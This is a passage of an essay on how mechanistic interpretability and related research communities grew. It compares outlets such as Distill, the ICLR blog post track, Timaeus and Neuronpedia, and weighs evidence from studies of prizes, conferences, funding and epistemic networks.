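The Circuits and self-organising systems threads had the same journal, format and rules, and both were active in 2020 and 2021. Neither attracted many outside authors, so an open channel and an offer of small projects were not enough to turn readers into contributors. But these are only two threads, and both teams may just happen to have been poor at recruiting.

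Mechanistic interpretability afterwards grew much more than neural cellular automata did. Its 2026 workshop alone received 801 submissions, about twice the number of entries that Lemke and colleagues found for neural cellular automata over more than six years. Both subjects had threads, so the format cannot explain the difference. More likely explanations are money, jobs, concern about AI safety, the rise of language models and Anthropic's decision to start another site.

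It is also unclear how much the second thread contributed to its own subject. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* came out as an ordinary Distill article more than six months before the thread opened, and the editors added it to the thread later. Later researchers credit this article. Spitznagel and Keuper write that it introduced the concept, dwoiwode calls it the seminal paper, and Lemke and colleagues recommend it and its interactive demonstration to beginners. One good article with code anyone could run may have had more influence than the thread's other three articles and the Slack channel combined.

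The comparison shows that a subject can keep growing for years after its original outlet closes. It cannot show whether research on neural cellular automata would have grown faster with a successor site, or whether either subject would have done as well if its first articles had appeared outside Distill.

### A reviewed home for blog posts

In 2022 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, began accepting blog posts. The founders of its blog post track worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues argued that competition for conference places encouraged researchers to oversell their results.

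Like Distill, the track was meant to win formal credit for unusual work, a goal Distill's editors had by then given up. According to ICLR's call for posts, few researchers keep an active blog because universities and employers do not value posts as much as papers. The organisers therefore offered peer review and a chance to present at the conference.

The organisers learned from how much work Distill required. They ask for posts in simple text formats and reject the standard of "100+ hours" per article that they attribute to Distill. They prefer clear writing to elaborate interactive diagrams. These choices remove much of the editing that exhausted Distill's volunteers.

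The track has grown under these rules. It accepted 20 of just over 60 submissions in 2022, and ICLR (2024) announced 22 accepted posts in 2024. In 2025 the track accepted 48 of 96 submissions, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. ICLR (2026) lists 56 posts for the fifth edition. The acceptance rate rose from about a third in the first year to half in 2025.

Almost anyone can contribute. Reviewers do not know who wrote a post, authors must declare conflicts of interest, and nobody may use a post to advertise their own earlier papers. Critics had accused Distill of promoting its editors, and these rules make the same complaint less likely.

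The track has also published the kind of criticism that Distill's threads mostly lacked. A runner-up for best post in 2025 examined reports that language models arrange related concepts in neat geometric patterns. It found that such patterns arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions, so they may reveal little about the model.

In 2026 Andy Arditi used the track to offer a simpler explanation of a similar finding. Other researchers had given language models long random walks through a network of words, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models' internal representations came to resemble a map of the network, and the models predicted valid next steps. The obvious interpretation was that the models had built the map and used it to make these predictions.

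Arditi argued that induction heads, which continue patterns such as ABABA, were enough to do the task. If B followed A earlier in the walk, predicting B the next time A appears always gives a valid step. When he disabled these heads, the model did much worse than when he disabled random ones. Induction also depends on heads that mix each word's representation with that of the previous word, which here is always a neighbour. Arditi applied one round of this mixing to random representations and got a similar map. The map could therefore be a by-product of induction, with no role in the predictions.

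Someone who follows interpretability would have to look for Arditi's post among 55 others. At least two of the 56 posts in 2026 are about mechanistic interpretability, while most of the rest cover subjects such as image generation, reinforcement learning and search. The website shuffles the posts every six hours. This is fair to authors, but readers who visit on different days see different posts at the top and cannot assume that others have read the same ones.

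The process is also slow. Submissions were due by 7 December 2025, decisions came on 21 February, and the published posts are dated 27 April. An informal note on Anthropic's site could have prompted several rounds of replies in that time. The track is a respectable place to publish individual posts, but it covers too wide a range and moves too slowly to coordinate a small field. The track had already existed for three years when Oderinwale wrote in 2025 that Distill had no successor.

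### Launching a field on purpose

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, whereas most mechanistic research examines a trained network. Its founders set out to create a field. From 2023 they used many of the methods that had developed with less planning in mechanistic interpretability, including forum posts, a summit, teaching material and a list of problems.

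The organisation at its centre is Timaeus, a non-profit whose founders began planning it in June 2023. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), published on 22 October, described the organisation's focus as doing research and training researchers. The team worked remotely and collaborated mainly through online seminars and a Discord server. It had just hired several research assistants, so the project had paid staff from the start.

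Much of the research relies on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics about models in which many weight settings work equally well. A central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a locally best solution, the volume of weight settings whose error is within ε of that solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε gets small.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its error is w². The error is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of width 2ε<sup>1/2</sup>, so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the range has width 2ε<sup>1/4</sup> and λ is 1/4. With ε = 0.0001, the widths are 0.02 and 0.2. The second solution is simpler in the sense that a much wider range of weights works almost equally well.

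Researchers can estimate the coefficient λ repeatedly while a network trains. A rise suggests that the network has moved to a more complicated solution, which may mean that a new structure has formed. They can then look for the structure at that point in training instead of searching the finished network. In the early post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, two of the founders explained λ and how to estimate it.

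In its first four months, Timaeus released a software package with notebooks for beginners and gave talks at ten places, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. Its collaborators in Amsterdam had helped to organise a four-day workshop shortly before the launch, and a seven-day conference in Oxford was part of the same programme. The talks resembled the funder's private letters, since people at one talk did not know who attended the others. The conference was more like the notice on the wall, because attendees could see who else was there.

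The founders also wanted to recruit from established sciences. Timaeus described the subject as a bridge between AI alignment and fields such as physics and biology. It planned to teach a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at the University of Melbourne in late 2024. The founders of mechanistic interpretability had made much less effort to reach the NLP researchers who were already working on similar questions.

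Researchers outside Timaeus contributed early on. Two of the first papers that Timaeus lists, on estimating the learning coefficient in large models and on how models learn to use information in their prompts, have eight authors between them, of whom two belonged to Timaeus and two were independent researchers. But two papers on the early list were mostly or entirely complete before the organisation launched, so Timaeus brought existing research under its name as well as starting new work.

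The main scientific doubt was about phase transitions, which are sudden changes during training. The founders wrote that these were known to occur in neural networks, but that nobody knew how common they were or whether they would be useful for alignment. A reader of *Announcing Timaeus* on LessWrong questioned whether they were known to occur at all. The reader knew of many large networks whose error falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but of no clear case that met physicists' definition. If such transitions are rare outside toy models, a research programme that looks for them will have less to find.

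There seems to be no published count of the people now working on developmental interpretability. By early 2024 there were at least ten, counting the three founders and everyone who wrote the two early papers. In December 2025 Jesse Hoogland, the executive director of Timaeus, was still presenting new work from the organisation, including methods for finding circuits and for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. The field probably has tens of researchers, since one small organisation is still at its centre, but this is a guess.

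Timaeus therefore started a field deliberately and kept it going for at least two years, though apparently not on the scale of mechanistic interpretability. Its subject, singular learning theory, draws on advanced geometry, which makes it harder to get into than neural cellular automata, which a student can train by running a notebook. Mechanistic interpretability was also already well known by 2023, so newcomers who wanted to understand neural networks had an alternative with more colleagues and jobs.

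### Neuronpedia and shared tools

Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research, is a shared tool for researchers, whereas Distill and Timaeus offered them a shared literature. Users can look up a feature in a publicly available model, see which texts activate it, and examine the circuits that connect it to other features.

Neuronpedia has revived one of the most useful parts of the Circuits thread, which was that everyone could study the same neuron in InceptionV1. Teams that train their own sparse autoencoders get different features, so they cannot easily check one another's findings. If they use the same autoencoder on Neuronpedia, they can link to a particular feature and discuss the same evidence.

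In the earlier example of forty researchers, each gained 2 for every colleague on the shared topic, so joining was better than working alone only if more than 15 others joined. Suppose a free tool saves enough time on the shared topic to be worth an extra 10 to anyone who works on it. Joining is then better if more than 10 others join, which makes the tipping point easier to reach, but someone who expects nobody else to join will still work alone.

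A reading list can change that expectation because each reader knows that others have seen the same recommendation. People who browse features on a website generally cannot see who else is looking at the same ones. They may know the tool is popular, but not which of its thousands of features interest other researchers or what those researchers plan to do next.

A joint report published on Neuronpedia in August 2025 filled some of this gap. In it, researchers from several organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described research on circuits, following Anthropic's work on circuit tracing earlier that year. Readers might have taken such a report as one company's view if it had appeared on Anthropic's own site. Neuronpedia belonged to neither laboratory, so it was closer to the neutral ground that Olah had wanted Distill to provide. The report also showed outsiders that rival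 teams were working on the same methods and had read one another's results.

This suggests that a tool can only partly replace a reading list. Neuronpedia gives researchers the same things to study, but they still need articles to learn which questions others care about. By July 2026, when its blog covered the Jacobian lens, Neuronpedia was providing some of both.

Shared tools can also narrow a field. Models and methods that a platform already supports are easier to study, so researchers may choose them even when others would suit their question better. For example, a platform that offered only sparse autoencoders would make it harder to pursue Cammarata's argument that individual neurons are often clear enough.

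Useful tools also don't always become standard. The original articles on neural cellular automata came with separate notebooks that had no common settings, so their results were hard to compare. Other programmers later wrote at least two general libraries, one of which ran simulations up to 2,000 times faster. Spitznagel and Keuper then added a third, designed for fair comparisons between versions of the method. Each may be good, but choosing a library poses the same problem as choosing a topic, because the best choice depends partly on what other researchers choose.

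The table compares the four attempts.

| Attempt | What it copied | Who paid | Outside contributors | What it produced | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organising systems thread (2020) | The rules and format of the Circuits thread | Google employed three of the five authors | One author joined after the first article | Four articles | No, but research on the subject continues |
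| ICLR blog post track (2022) | Distill's aim of formal credit, without its design standards | The conference and its organisers' employers | Open to anyone, with blind review | At least 146 posts | Yes, with a fifth edition in 2026 |
| Developmental interpretability (2023) | Forum posts, a chat server, shared code and a problem list | Timaeus, a non-profit | Independent and university researchers | Papers, software and conferences | Yes, as of December 2025 |
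| Neuronpedia | A common set of features to study, as with InceptionV1 | Decode Research | Researchers from several organisations | A feature and circuit browser and the joint report | Yes, as of July 2026 |

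## Evidence on whether such outlets make a field grow

Mechanistic interpretability grew quickly after its main outlets appeared. Testing whether the outlets contributed to this growth requires measuring it and estimating how much would have happened without them. Rough counts of the growth exist, but the best evidence for the estimate comes from other sciences.

### How much the field grew

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, sorted 80,814 papers by topic, covering the main papers at five leading conferences on machine learning, language and computer vision from 2017 to 2025. Mechanistic interpretability accounted for 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

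Some of this growth is due to the conferences getting bigger, since they accepted 14,399 papers in 2024 and 19,800 in 2025. But mechanistic interpretability's share of all papers also rose 2.7-fold, from 0.19 percent to 0.51 percent, or about one paper in 200.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's Web of Science search found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. They note that such a search misses researchers who do this kind of work under another name, and picks up papers from other sciences, where "mechanistic" has long been an ordinary word. In PubMed, a medical database, most of the results concerned mechanisms of disease. Small changes in wording also change the results a great deal. When they searched for "mechanistic interpretation" together with "machine learning", they found five publications for 2024.

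The conference count has similar gaps. Khanbayov and Kurban used software to extract keywords from titles and authors' keyword lists, so they may have missed papers on sparse autoencoders that never name the field. They also left out workshops. The mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS in December 2025 received 320 submissions, more than three times their figure for the whole year.

Neither count covers forum posts or Anthropic's site. Both probably exaggerate the growth, because a researcher who posted on LessWrong in 2022 and presented at a conference in 2025 shows up only in 2025. So does an NLP researcher who has adopted the new name. Barez and colleagues now include work from the 1980s in the field's history, which shows how broadly people can apply the name.

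The counts also do not separate the founding groups from everyone else, so they cannot show whether outsiders now produce most of the work, which was the test for critical mass.

### Why the timing proves little

The table shows the two counts alongside the dates of the main outlets and lists. A dash means the source has no figure for that year.

| Year | Outlets and lists that appeared | Conference papers (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Web of Science (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) |
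|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Alignment Forum | – | – |
| 2020 | Distill's Circuits thread | – | – |
| 2021 | Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site | – | – |
| 2022 | Nanda's 200 problems | – | 3 |
| 2023 | No major one | 13 | 9 |
| 2024 | Apollo's list and the first ICML workshop | 27 | 23 |
| 2025 | The review by Sharkey et al. | 100 | – |

The outlets appeared before the field grew, which is consistent with their having caused the growth, but the largest jump came five years after the Circuits thread opened. The delay may reflect the years newcomers need to learn the subject and the months papers take to appear. But if a delay of any length is allowed, almost any growth could be credited to almost any earlier outlet.

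OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month before Nanda began his list. Khanbayov and Kurban counted fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Neither subject needed a research thread to grow this quickly, because researchers could try the products themselves and see that others were trying them too.

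Growth of 3.7-fold was not unusual among rising topics. Between 2024 and 2025, papers on reasoning went from 47 to 216, and papers on video generation from 20 to 84. Khanbayov and Kurban selected these topics because they grew fast, so they don't show how fast a typical topic grew. But it seems unlikely that each had an equivalent of Distill.

Interpretability as a whole also grew quickly. At its peak between 2023 and 2025, the general keyword appeared in 4.4 times as many papers as in 2022. Only 30 of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022 later tripled their number of papers. Many researchers who use the general term never took part in the forums, so something else must explain the growth in their papers.

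Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the spread of language models increased the pressure to understand them. They think this demand could raise mechanistic interpretability output to between 300 and 500 papers a year by 2027. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Their forecasts also deserve caution, since only 19 of the 71 topics their method flagged in 2022 later tripled.

The demand created by language models also does not explain why mechanistic interpretability grew proportionally more than related approaches. In Web of Science, publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" roughly doubled, from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024, while those on mechanistic interpretability rose from 3 to 23. With a base of three, even a small increase produces a large ratio, and relabelling probably contributed. Language models may have brought people into the field while the outlets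 influenced which kind of interpretability they took up, but the counts would look much the same either way.

### What happens to a topic after a prize

Comparing topics that received public attention with similar topics that did not would be more informative. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) makes this comparison for prizes. A prize resembles an anchor outlet in that people in a discipline hear who won and can assume that their colleagues have heard too.

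Jin and colleagues collected 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 topics. They then matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at a statistically indistinguishable rate in the ten years before the prize. They compared growth on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of new researchers.

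They measured the later difference in logarithms:

Δ = log(prizewinning topic) − log(average of its matched topics)

Ten years after the prize, a prizewinning topic had about 40 percent more papers than its matched topics (Δ = 0.335, and e<sup>0.335</sup> ≈ 1.40). It also attracted 37 percent more newcomers, nearly half of them at the start of their careers. The gap began in the year after the prize.

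The opposite result was also plausible. Some sociologists had argued that people take a prize as a sign that the best work on a topic is over, and winners do tend to move on to new subjects. Funding does not seem to explain the growth. The gap remained when Jin and colleagues accounted for funding in 2,853 topics supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

However, they describe the link as non-causal. A prize committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before paper counts show it, and matching topics on past growth cannot rule that out. Also, about 40 percent of the prizewinning topics did not grow faster than their matched topics.

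Even if prizes caused the whole difference, it is small compared with the growth of interpretability. Growth of 40 percent over ten years is about 3.4 percent a year, whereas mechanistic interpretability's share of conference papers rose 2.7-fold in one year. Small topics can grow faster in percentage terms, so a thread might do more for a young subject than a prize does for an established one. But an outlet with the effect of an ordinary prize would explain very little of the growth since 2023.

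A prize is only a moderately good stand-in for a research thread. The gap was larger after prizes for recent work and after prizes limited to one discipline, which fits the idea of a narrow outlet for new results. But prize committees reward topics that already have a record, while the founders of a thread have to attract people before it has one. A prize also lacks the guidance on what to do next that a problem list is meant to give newcomers.

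### A conference that a hurricane cancelled

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans because of Hurricane Isaac, less than 48 hours before the planned opening on 30 August. The programme was already complete, so there was a full list of the papers people would have presented.

de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation to measure what a conference does for a paper. They compared the 2012 papers with those from the previous three years, and then subtracted the change over the same period at a similar political science conference that had gone ahead. This removes anything that affected all political science papers in 2012. In total they followed 29,142 papers.

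Within four years, 14.5 percent of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. De Leon and McQuillin estimate that the cancellation lowered this share by 5.7 percentage points. By that estimate, about 20 percent would have been cited if the meeting had taken place, a relative increase of about 40 percent.

Other results were weaker. The effect on a paper's chance of receiving five or more citations within four years was not statistically significant. When de Leon and McQuillin restricted the two-year comparison to closely matched papers, the effects were significant only if they also compared authors with themselves. The download results relied on the roughly 10 percent of papers available on one website.

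After the cancellation, the organisers posted a printed programme to every participant. This is relevant to problem lists because political scientists could see what everyone else was working on and knew that their colleagues had the same list. Their papers still lost citations, so the programme did not replace the conversations.

The paper also summarises a companion study by the same authors of what participants did next. The cancellation made people 16 percent less likely to write a later paper with someone else on the programme, and new partnerships formed more often within existing circles. But participants did not produce fewer papers, even when the count was adjusted for quality. The meeting seems to have affected who worked together and whose work others noticed, but it had no detectable effect on how much research participants did.

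Evidence that people read or cite an outlet may not show that a field has grown, because citations to papers from one meeting may simply replace citations to other papers. The study is relevant to interpretability workshops, and perhaps to the conversations in Distill's Slack, but less so to a thread that people read alone. It also concerns an established discipline with thousands of members, who had other chances to meet.

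### Ninety minutes in the same room

Unlike researchers who rely on a natural experiment, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues could decide who met whom in their study, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. In early 2012, Harvard offered $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, and 402 people took part.

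Each evening, the organisers divided the participants at random among four rooms. For 45 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with the posters and contact details of the participants from all three evenings. Two people from different rooms therefore had the same written information about each other as two people from the same room, but had no chance to talk during the session.

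Among pairs from different rooms, 0.16 percent applied for a grant together, compared with 0.28 percent of pairs from the same room, an increase of 75 percent. This was about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital, which is large for an hour and a half spent in the same room.

The effect is very small in absolute numbers. Twelve rooms with about 33 people each contain some 6,500 pairs, and an extra 0.12 percent of those is about eight joint applications. With so few applications, the estimate is imprecise, and it was significant at the 5 or 10 percent level depending on the statistical model. A joint application is also only a first step towards research.

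As with the posted programme, both groups had the list, and contact in person made a further difference. Neither study shows what a list achieves by itself, because nobody went without one. But both suggest that the parts of an outlet that put people in touch may matter more than its articles. A hackathon or a MATS cohort is close to what Boudreau and colleagues tested. Distill's Slack offered something similar in writing, though people had to start the conversation themselves.

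The effect was strongest for pairs in the same clinical area. Meetings may therefore be better at connecting people who already work in similar areas than at connecting separate groups, such as mechanistic and NLP researchers.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The NIH regularly invites proposals on topics it wants scientists to study. These invitations are the closest thing in this evidence to a problem list, but they also offer funding. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the invitations to estimate how much funding it takes to move scientists to a new topic, and found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount.

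According to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to shift a scientist's work by one standard deviation. Myers called this a qualitatively small difference. The published abstract does not repeat the figure, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

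Scientists mostly applied for funding when the topic was close to their existing work. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, being in the top 1 percent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but it mattered far less than similarity.

If $1 million a year barely changes what an established biomedical scientist studies, a free online list of problems is unlikely to do more. Changing subject may be easier in interpretability, where a small project needs a laptop rather than a laboratory. But the main lesson is probably that outlets can more easily attract people who are new to research. Students have no research programme to abandon, and Nanda wrote his list for beginners. In the prize study, many of the newcomers to prizewinning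 topics were also just starting out.

Myers's result also helps explain why NLP researchers adopted the name "mechanistic interpretability" so readily, since they could do so without changing the direction of their research.

Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of getting scientists to change research direction.

### When sharing everything leads people astray

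An outlet that everyone reads could also help a field settle on the wrong idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman made the best-known argument for this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model economists had developed to study social learning.

In Zollman's model, each researcher chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better. After each round, they update their beliefs using their own results and those of their contacts. Zollman ran some simulations in which everyone saw all the results, and others in which the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups reached agreement faster but settled on the worse method more often.

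People who give up on the new method stop producing evidence about it, so they can stay wrong about it. Suppose the established method works 50 percent of the time and the new one works 60 percent of the time. Three researchers know that the new method's success rate is either 60 or 40 percent, but are only 60 percent confident that it is 60. Each tries the new method ten times, and they get 3, 5 and 6 successes.

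By Bayes' rule, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the new method by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. If the researchers keep their results to themselves, the first becomes 23 percent confident and gives up, the second stays at 60 percent and the third rises to 77 percent. The other two keep testing the method and may eventually persuade the first to return to it. If they pool their results, they have 14 successes and 16 failures, so all three drop to 40 percent and give up, and nobody will find out that they were wrong.

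Over all possible results of the first round, the probabilities are:

| | Results pooled | Results kept private |
|---|---|---|
| A given researcher gives up the better method | 9.7% | 16.6% |
| All three give it up | 9.7% | 0.5% |

Pooling makes each researcher less likely to be wrong, but greatly raises the chance that they will all be wrong at the same time. This problem differs from the herding that Morris and Shin described, because the researchers here don't care about agreeing with each other.

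Later work has cast doubt on how often this happens. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor varied the numbers in Zollman's model and found that limited communication helped only when the problem was hard, because there were few researchers, each collected little data, or the two methods were nearly equal in quality. Pooled results are less likely to mislead a larger group. In the example, the chance that they mislead everyone in the first round falls from about 10 percent with three researchers to under 2 percent with ten. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the model's assumptions about how scientists interact and choose theories, and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances.

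A young field may well meet the conditions that Rosenstock and colleagues identified, since it has few people, little data and no agreement on how to judge results. Research on single neurons may be an example in interpretability. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence about neurons, more people should have kept checking it. But some researchers did keep studying neurons, and the early evidence may have accurately described the networks of the time.

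Zollman's model describes people reading one another's results, so it is closer to a research thread than to a problem list. A list could even protect against the trap if its writers deliberately included unfashionable methods, as Anthropic's team did when it asked outsiders for alternatives to the superposition hypothesis. The number of researchers in the model is fixed, so it bears only on whether a field grows in a good direction, not on whether it grows at all.

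### An experiment with problem lists

None of these studies tested an outlet like the ones that interpretability researchers used. Problem lists would be the easiest kind to test, because they are cheap to produce and it is possible to hold some of them back. The experiment could work like this:

1. Experienced researchers in many narrow subjects each write a list of 20 problems and deposit it with a registry, which keeps it sealed.
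2. The organisers pair subjects of similar size and recent growth.
3. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide which list to publish now. The other stays sealed for five years.
4. Judges who do not know which lists came out search the literature for work on every problem in both groups.

The sealed lists would show how often researchers work on such problems without a published list, which is unknown for Nanda's problems. According to the count at the end of 2024, people had done some work on 29 of his 200 problems, but they might have worked on many of those anyway. If judges found work on 15 percent of published problems and 9 percent of sealed ones, publishing the lists would account for 6 percentage points, not 15.

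To detect a difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding a real effect, the organisers would need about 460 problems in each group. That assumes the problems are independent, but problems on the same list tend to succeed or fail together. Even a correlation of 0.05 within lists would nearly double the number needed, to about 900 problems, or 45 lists, per group. Mechanistic interpretability could not supply separate subjects for all 90 lists, so the organisers would have to recruit from many fields.

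They could also test whether common knowledge matters. In a third group of subjects, researchers would receive the list privately, like the funder's letters in the opening example, without being told who else had it. In the public group, they would see the same kind of list on a page that names its other readers. If public lists led to more work than private ones, the difference would measure the effect of knowing that others were looking at the same problems. If both led to the same amount of work, good ideas would be enough without a focal point.

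Counting completed problems would not show whether a subject had grown. The organisers would also need to record:

- how many people published on the subject for the first time, and how many of them had no link to the list's author
- the total output of the subject and its neighbours, in case the list only moved people from one to the other
- how many researchers continued to work on alternatives that the list left out

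Useful answers would take several years. In the prize study, the gaps between prizewinning and matched topics were 17 to 30 percent after five years and 25 to 55 percent after ten. *Engineering serendipity*, a study of randomised meetings at a medical imaging symposium in early 2012, offers a precedent for such a long wait, as it tracked pairs of scientists for six years through the keywords, co-authors and citations of their papers.

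Researchers can randomise publicity. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* reports an experiment during the 2022–2023 hiring season for economists. The researchers set up a Twitter account, gained more than 2,000 followers and used it to promote job candidates' papers. They registered their plans in advance and, as the title indicates, found that the promotion helped.

Five years is a long time to hold back a list, though. Nanda stopped recommending his after nineteen months, and authors with a good problem will want to share it. The organisers could instead publish each list in a randomly chosen month over two years, then compare work on the published lists with work on those not yet published. Authors would find this easier to accept, but it would only detect effects that appear quickly. It might work for the beginner problems that Nanda expected to take days or weeks, but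 would probably miss a student who reads a list, spends a year learning the subject and then joins the field.

The author's reputation would also complicate the experiment. Many people read Nanda's list because he had written it, so the organisers would need some lists from well-known researchers and some from little-known ones. Research threads would be much harder to test this way. The Circuits team spent months on ten neurons, and an experiment would need dozens of teams willing to do similar work and have its publication decided at random.
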